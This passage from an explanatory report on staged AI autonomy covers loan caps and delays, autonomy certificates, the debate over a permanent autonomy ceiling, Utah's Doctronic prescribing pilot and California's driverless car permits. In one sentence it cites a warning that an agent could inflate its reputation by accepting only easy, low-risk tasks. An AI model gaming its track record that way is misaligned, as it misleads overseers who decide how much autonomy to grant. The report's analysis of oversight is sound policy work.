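The 150 loans have to be small. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 applications each month are small enough for the cap. Officers could review 150 of them in about two weeks. If they instead chose 150 at random from all applications, only four or five would be small, too few to learn much about how System B handles small loans.

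Letting System B approve the 300 small loans would save the bank $30,000 a month in reviews and cost it at most $7,500 in bad loans. The cap also limits the loss from the fault that a record can't rule out. If all 300 loans went bad in the same month, the bank would lose at most $1.5 million, compared with $40 million in the earlier example. The bank could absorb that loss with its $30 million of capital, so it no longer has to prove that such a month will never happen.

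This works only if the bank limits total lending as well as the size of each loan. Otherwise, a fraudster who found a weakness in System B could send it thousands of small applications. Software outside System B should enforce both limits so that System B can't raise them.

The drawback is that officers still have to review the other 9,700 applications. A cap improves safety mostly by reducing how much the system decides alone. The bank will want to raise the cap after a few good months, but small loans are poor evidence about larger ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Before raising the cap to $10,000, the bank should look for about 300 clean loans between $5,000 and $10,000. Utah's prescribing pilot restricts consequences differently, by limiting the system to a list of drugs.

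### Delays before a decision takes effect

A delay can make a decision reversible for a while. System B approves roughly 67 loans alone each day. Suppose the bank holds each one for 24 hours, and an officer checks three of each day's loans. If officers catch 60% of the bad loans they check, a single bad loan has less than a 3% chance of being stopped, so the hold hardly helps with ordinary errors.

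Reviewing three loans from a batch helps a great deal when a shared fault makes every loan in it bad. The chance that the officer misses all three is $0.4^3$, or about 6%, if the misses are independent. In normal conditions the officer would find a bad loan this way only about once in four months, so finding one is a good reason to hold the whole batch and investigate. The bank would pay about $300 a day for the reviews, and borrowers would wait a day longer.

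Delays aren't always practical. A car can't wait a day before braking, and a bank that holds card payments for 24 hours will lose customers. A delay is also useless if nobody reviews the decisions during it.

### Autonomy certificates

A customer or regulator can't easily see whether a developer has kept an agent within its limits. Feng and colleagues propose that developers obtain an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. They define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Each certificate covers one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings.

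An outside body would issue the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or private companies. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", which resembles a safety case but argues that the agent will stay at or below a certain level of autonomy. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or setting could invalidate the certificate, in which case the developer would have to renew it.

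Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent by first giving it a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required score, it is at the highest level of autonomy. If not, a user approves its actions, then also gives feedback, and so on until it succeeds. The least help it needs to reach the score determines its level.

Certificates would make it harder to widen an agent's permissions quietly, because a developer who connected System B to a payments account would have to go back to the issuer. But a certificate limits how independently an agent works, not how much harm it can do. Feng and colleagues point out that two agents carry similar risks if one earns money alone and the other needs only a simple approval to do the same. If the approver clicks without reading, the lower autonomy level on the certificate doesn't make the second agent safer.

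### The case for a permanent ceiling

Certificates, caps and safety cases all allow an agent to earn more autonomy, in principle. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should not build agents at the highest level of autonomy. They rank systems by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code with no constraints set by people in advance.

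Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that risk to people rises with autonomy, because each step up the scale gives away some control that people could have used to catch a mistake. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. People compared the warning with other systems and realised it was wrong. The researchers favour agents that leave people some control, which they think offer most of the benefits with less danger.

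The claim is right if the person an organisation removes was catching errors, and the added risk depends on what share of errors that person caught. If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, removing the reviewer lets through ten times as many. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, removal lets through only about 16% more.

Human control can also cause harm. Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, so a permanent rule requiring human drivers would probably have led to more injuries on the streets where Waymo operates. Feng and colleagues add that when material is too complex for users to understand, their involvement may introduce errors the agent would have avoided.

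In its study of how people use agents, Anthropic argued that it is too early to mandate particular forms of human involvement, such as approval of every action. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary, describes the advice to policymakers as enabling people to intervene instead of imposing rigid controls. The company sells agents and would lose from strict rules, but its data give its argument some support. Its experienced users approved less often and interrupted more often, and a law requiring approvals would have pushed them back towards the kind of supervision that its testers did badly.

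This is a good objection to a rule about how people should supervise, but a weaker objection to a ceiling on autonomy. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* itself treats keeping humans in control as a principle that is in tension with the independence that makes agents useful. Mitchell and colleagues' ceiling also allows more autonomy than their paper's title suggests. System B can't write its own code or exceed its cap, so it wouldn't count as fully autonomous in their sense even if no officer ever saw a loan.

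The case for a permanent limit is strongest when nobody can collect a useful record of similar decisions, cap the loss from a mistake or reverse it. A decision to launch nuclear weapons meets all three conditions, but few decisions in a bank do. As a middle position, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes reducing human involvement in stages as an agent proves reliable, while still allowing for a person to authorise high-risk actions. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but doesn't test it.

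### Completing a task and governing people

Some people want a limit on autonomy for reasons largely unrelated to error rates. Tomašev and colleagues note that a fully autonomous agent would have to be trusted with moral decisions, and that society may never choose to permit this because current agents make them so poorly. That reason could weaken as agents improve. But someone might believe that only people, or those they elect, have the right to make certain decisions, and would therefore object even to an agent that made those decisions perfectly.

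This issue became public in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a dispute among AI companies. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that, according to the report, some people inside Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) recounts that Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society and OpenAI's Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

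Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he opposes handing governance to AI but has a more mixed view of particular tasks. He thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases to give AI more agency in driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software, but said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

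Amodei's distinction is useful at the extremes. Choosing when a car should brake is a task, and choosing a country's tax rates is government. The distinction is much less clear for a system that decides every welfare claim in a country. A system that interprets the rules for hundreds of thousands of people is governing them in practice, even if each claim looks like a task. Robodebt did this with a single faulty formula. Canada's impact levels do not require this distinction, because they depend partly on how serious and reversible the effects on people are.

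### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about facts that organisations could check. To find out whether people or software supervise better, the bank could plant 100 faulty files among loans that officers approve and 100 similar ones among loans that an automated check screens, which would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. If officers did better on the largest loans, the bank would have good grounds for keeping officers on those loans, but if they did worse, a permanent rule keeping them there would need another justification.

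Testing safety cases would take longer. A regulator could compare systems companies promoted on their records alone with similar systems whose safety cases also had to pass an independent review, and count the serious failures afterwards. The ACCA paper calls for a narrower comparison of its method with other good ways of updating permissions, which it says nobody has done yet. For caps, the bank would mainly need to know whether people can get round them, and it can hire people to try.

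These results would help much less with disasters too rare to appear in any trial. The dispute over those is mostly about who has to prove what. Supporters of a ceiling want proof of safety before a person gives up control, while opponents want evidence that the person is preventing harm. A lower error rate also doesn't address the objection that a machine has no right to make a decision.

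## Staged autonomy in prescribing and driving

Utah and California both grant AI systems autonomy in stages, but they rely on very different evidence to decide when a person can give up control. Utah is letting an AI system from Doctronic gradually take over renewing some prescriptions, and California licenses companies to run cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A patient who has run out of refills can ask Doctronic's chatbot for more of the same medicine. The system checks the patient's identity, reads the label in a photo of the old bottle and compares it with the record in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the request to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new medicine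 or change a dose.

State and federal laws don't technically allow software to refill prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). But Utah waived its own rules, and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The system went live the following January. The agreement lists 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may abuse them. It sets three stages:

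| Stage | Patients | What a doctor reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, after they have gone |

The unsupervised share changes only between stages one and two. It is zero in stage one. In stages two and three, every renewal the system approves takes effect before a doctor sees it, so the share stays the same even though doctors go from reading every renewal afterward to reading at most one in ten.

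Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, whatever the stage. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a doctor approves each one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". In stage three, that doctor will usually not have seen the request. The agreement shields doctors from state discipline when their only involvement in a renewal was having their name on it. A named doctor gives a patient someone to hold responsible, but these renewals are still unsupervised.

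### What the system has to do to move up

Sources differ on what the figure of 250 counts. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients, regardless of medication, and so does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary on the pilot. But Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The January report was therefore wrong about the signed agreement but close to the current rule.

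The new rule is much better because doctors review each group of drugs separately. The agreement sorts its 192 drugs into nine classes, and the class that prevents blood clots has only five drugs, which can cause serious bleeding. Under the old rule, the whole list would have advanced together after the first 250 prescriptions. If patients asked for every drug equally often, only six or seven of those prescriptions would have been for one of these five drugs. If the new groups follow the nine classes, doctors will review 250 prescriptions for these drugs alone, and at least 2,250 overall.

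Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the evidence slightly. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. Three renewals for one person involve the same medical history, so they test the system less than renewals for three different people.

Sources also disagree about stage two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases at that stage. The agreement requires a review of every renewal for the next 1,000 patients and allows sampling only in stage three, where 10% is the top of the range. The office's list of changes to the contract doesn't include this change, so the 10% figure probably belongs to stage three.

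None of the state's published documents sets a level of performance that Doctronic must reach. The agreement lists only what to measure, which in stage one is the share of requests the system approves, how often doctors agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Stage two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and stage three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

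The office says a company advances only after it meets the benchmarks in its agreement, but that rule is hard to apply when the agreement gives no numbers for them. The 250 prescriptions are a minimum amount of evidence, and a system that agreed with doctors half the time would reach it as fast as one that always agreed. Advancing therefore depends on the office's approval, which outsiders can't predict or check.

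Utah has been stricter since. In October 2026 it approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). For pilots that diagnose as well as treat, the office requires two independent doctors to approve every prescription at the start. An application to move up requires at least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a rule that blocks the system from going on, for example when the patient is pregnant.

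Under the 95% threshold, a quibble counts the same as a dangerous mistake. The hard-stop rule applies only to errors that could seriously hurt someone, and it allows none.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from stage one. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, which raised the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor considered appropriate to 97%.

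Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. Per 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| System's decision | First doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

Neither doctor was satisfied with about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals. If the system did equally well in stage two, about 30 in every 1,000 renewals would reach a pharmacy before any doctor noticed that something was missing, though most might do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements up to then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk.

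Doctronic would fail the newer pilots' 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but would pass on the combined opinion. The combined figure is generous because a second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second doctor had reviewed all the renewals and also questioned 9% of them, including the 3% that both questioned, at least one doctor would have objected to 15% of the renewals, and only 85% would have satisfied both.

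Some disagreement is normal because doctors differ among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, which is a reasonable standard for a routine task. But the first doctors' objections reflected more than personal taste. The second doctors questioned about a third of the disputed renewals. If the objections had been only a matter of taste, they should have questioned about 9%, the same as for any other renewals.

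The state's figures come without the number of cases. A blog post, *If it looks like a press release*, criticizes the data sheet for giving many percentages with no denominator, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample only as small. Without the number of cases, readers can't tell how precise the agreement rate is. If there were 250 requests, 180 ended in a recommendation, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With 70 requests, the range would be about 80% to 96%.

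The doctors who reviewed the renewals worked for Doctronic, which wanted the pilot to succeed, and they relied on information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might not have known to ask either, and could have approved the system's mistake. Automation bias could also have made the doctors too ready to accept its recommendations. Nobody has published how often the doctors caught the system's errors, which the company could measure by planting faulty requests. The state has begun an independent review of the data.

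The company wants to make the system less cautious. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would avoid some of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but doctors thought 193 other escalations were right, and a looser setting will probably approve some of those requests too. A tuned system would also need new evidence, since the existing record came from the cautious version. In the state's data sheet, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

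### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, before those results came out, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor checks the dose, looks for side effects and asks whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

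The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that a doctor was already approving every renewal, so the pilot met the normal standard of care. They said they received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, and they invited the board to look at the data with them.

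That is a fair answer to a demand to stop stage one, as long as the reviewing doctors catch mistakes, but it doesn't address stage two, when the doctor's approval is no longer required. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a better-targeted demand in a letter to the board, urging it to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. That condition would let the pilot keep collecting evidence while doctors still approve everything.

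The state soon conceded part of the board's medical argument. In a *Policy Memorandum* (2026) dated May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. A Surescripts record shows which medicines a patient has collected but not kidney function, blood pressure or a recent diagnosis. The office accepted that these gaps matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

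The office nevertheless recommended encouraging access to records without requiring it. It cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement could shut out the people the pilot is most likely to help. The memo also notes that doctors often approve refills from a queue without much checking, and that a Utah pharmacist can already issue an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The comparison with the queue is reasonable, but the emergency refill is weaker support because it is a stopgap from a pharmacist who may know the patient.

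One of the memo's arguments for leniency is that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposes a recent blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure pill on the list, and up-to-date laboratory results for three drugs that prevent clots. The list evidently still contained some medicines for which a doctor would want test results.

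The memo's other proposals would limit the harm from a mistake with specific drugs. The system would ask patients on those three clot-preventing drugs about bleeding before each refill and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. The initial supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. For steroids such as prednisone, the system could never renew a short course by itself. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats.

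Flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, have since been removed, leaving 190 of the original 192 drugs on Doctronic's public list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. On the same page, Doctronic advertises the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement allows this in stages two and three, but in stage one a doctor has to approve every renewal.

The pilot was still in stage one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it, about seven months after the partnership began. By then, the AI office had set up a joint working group with the board. The initial 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to the office's FAQ, which is recent enough to cover the acne pilot, the office decides whether to grant an extension. The move to stage two still needs the office's approval.

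Some critics worry more about later changes to the system. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, on the risk of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the system first received. Pavelle has said that Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown the system to be safe. A good record with pills would be weak evidence that the system is safe with drugs it has never handled.

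### What a monthly sample can find

Suppose the system reaches stage three and renews 1,000 prescriptions a month. At the lowest rate the agreement allows, doctors check 50 of them. If a fault affects a share $q$ of renewals and doctors check $m$ at random, the chance that at least one faulty renewal is in the sample is:

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

| Renewals with the fault | 50 checked | 100 checked | All 1,000 checked |
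|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 63% |

A sample of 50 would probably find a common fault, such as a bad software update that spoils one renewal in 20, but it has only about a 5% chance of finding one that affects one renewal in 1,000. Over a year of such samples, that chance rises to 45%, and by then about 12 patients would have had a faulty renewal. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 3,000 checks, or five years.

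These figures hold only if doctors recognise every faulty renewal they see. If they recognise only 60%, the monthly chance of finding the rare fault falls to 3%.

Whether a 5% chance of finding a faulty renewal is good enough depends on the drug. Missing a rare mistake is acceptable for vitamin D, but with a drug that prevents clots it could kill someone. Doctors could get much more from the same 50 checks by focusing on the riskiest drugs. If patients ask for all drugs equally often, about 26 of the 1,000 renewals will be for the five drugs that prevent clots. Doctors could read all 26 and choose the other 24 at random. They would then see every renewal in the most dangerous group, while the chance of finding any one faulty renewal elsewhere would fall only from 5% to about 2.5%.

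The earlier stages don't rule out rare faults either. Even if 250 renewals in one drug group produced no serious errors, the error rate could still be 1.2%, which would mean 144 serious errors a year at 1,000 renewals a month.

Mistakes can also be found without a review. Doctronic has to label its renewals so that pharmacists know an AI system wrote them, and a pharmacist can send any of them to a doctor. The company must also report complaints and any harm to a patient that it learns of. But harm from a long-term medicine is often slow and hard to trace. If a patient's kidneys gradually fail on a drug that a doctor would have stopped, people may never connect the damage with a renewal six months earlier.

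### California's three permits

Car crashes are much easier to notice than prescribing errors, which makes regulating driverless cars easier in one respect. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment as a public service. A company that wants to charge for rides in driverless cars also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

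To test cars with a driver, the company has to try them under controlled conditions before they go on public roads, train its test drivers, and show that it could pay up to $5 million in damages. The driver is the main protection at this stage, much as the approving doctor is in Utah.

For driverless testing, the company must certify that the car can operate without a driver in the conditions it is meant for. It also needs a communication link to a remote operator and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the car. For deployment, it must submit its test results and certify that it considers the cars safe for the public. The cars need a data recorder and must meet federal vehicle standards or have an exemption.

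These rules date from 2018 and originally set no minimum test distance. The DMV adopted new regulations in April 2026. Its 2025 drafts kept the three permits but required 50,000 miles of testing before a car could move up a stage, and 500,000 miles for a heavy truck. The drafts also required a safety case. The final regulations probably do the same.

A minimum of 50,000 miles proves little about safety. At the human injury rate that RAND used, an average driver has a 96% chance of covering that distance without a reported injury. A car with ten times that injury rate would have a 68% chance. Covering 50,000 miles without a reported injury is compatible with a rate about 78 times the human one. The minimum can screen out cars that barely work, but a company has to show by other means that its cars are safe enough to run without a driver.

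The mileage and Utah's 250 prescriptions are enough to expose frequent mistakes but not nearly enough to rule out the rare ones that people fear most. California compensates by asking for evidence about how the company built and tested the car, while Utah relies on a doctor's review and a restricted list of drugs.

### The suspension of Cruise

A rare fault can go undetected despite a long driving record, as California's best-known demotion shows. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She was badly hurt. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact.

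On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect, mainly because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, the video it saw at its first meeting with the company ended before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired concluded later that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection but hadn't explained what happened at the end.

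Cruise kept its permit for testing with a driver, so the DMV in effect sent it back to the first stage. The company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

By the time of the crash, Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. This crash, which a human driver caused, would barely have changed their rate of crashes per mile, and disengagement reports would not have helped either. The crash mattered because of how the software behaved in a situation that almost never occurs. Every Cruise car ran the same software, so each of them might have done the same thing. That is a good reason to take a whole fleet off the road after one event, even though one event is very weak evidence about the average rate.

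Restrictions on where and how fast a car may drive did not prevent the injury. Cruise's first deployment permit from the DMV, issued in 2021, limited its cars to parts of San Francisco, to the hours between 10 pm and 6 am and to 30 miles an hour. The state later loosened those limits, but the car that dragged the woman was moving at less than a quarter of the original top speed. Low speed reduces the harm in most crashes, but it doesn't cap the harm as firmly as a limit on loan size caps a bank's loss.

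### Counts, limits and demotion

Both states combine counts with limits on consequences. The Utah office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Counts then determine when more autonomy can be requested for a system within those limits.

| | Doctronic | Utah's diagnose-and-treat pilots | California's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count before moving up | 250 prescriptions per drug group | Hundreds of cases | 50,000 test miles for a car, in the 2025 drafts |
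| Pass mark | None published | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | The DMV judges the company's evidence |
| Limits on consequences | About 190 drugs, supplies of up to 90 days | Narrow uses, such as acne treatments applied to the skin | Approved roads, speeds and weather |
| Demotion | The office can change or end the pilot | Automatic return to full review after a severe event | The DMV can restrict or suspend permits |

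Doctronic's agreement is weakest on demotion, because nothing in it sends the system back to stage one when results get worse. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can also ask for a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. But officials may hesitate to end a pilot they think is promising.

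In the newer pilots, a company has to report a severe harm, a data breach or a critical failure within 24 hours. Filing the report automatically pauses the system's autonomy and brings back review of every case, without anyone first having to decide whether the system was at fault. In California, by contrast, 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension, although some of that time was spent finding out what had happened.

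Automatic demotion still depends on someone noticing the harm and reporting it. Police and firefighters reached the Cruise crash within minutes, but the DMV still had trouble learning the most important fact about it because the company held the video. Doctronic holds nearly all the evidence about its system, and a bad prescription renewal has no witnesses. The independent review that Utah has begun would be most useful if the reviewers could choose the cases themselves and contact the patients.
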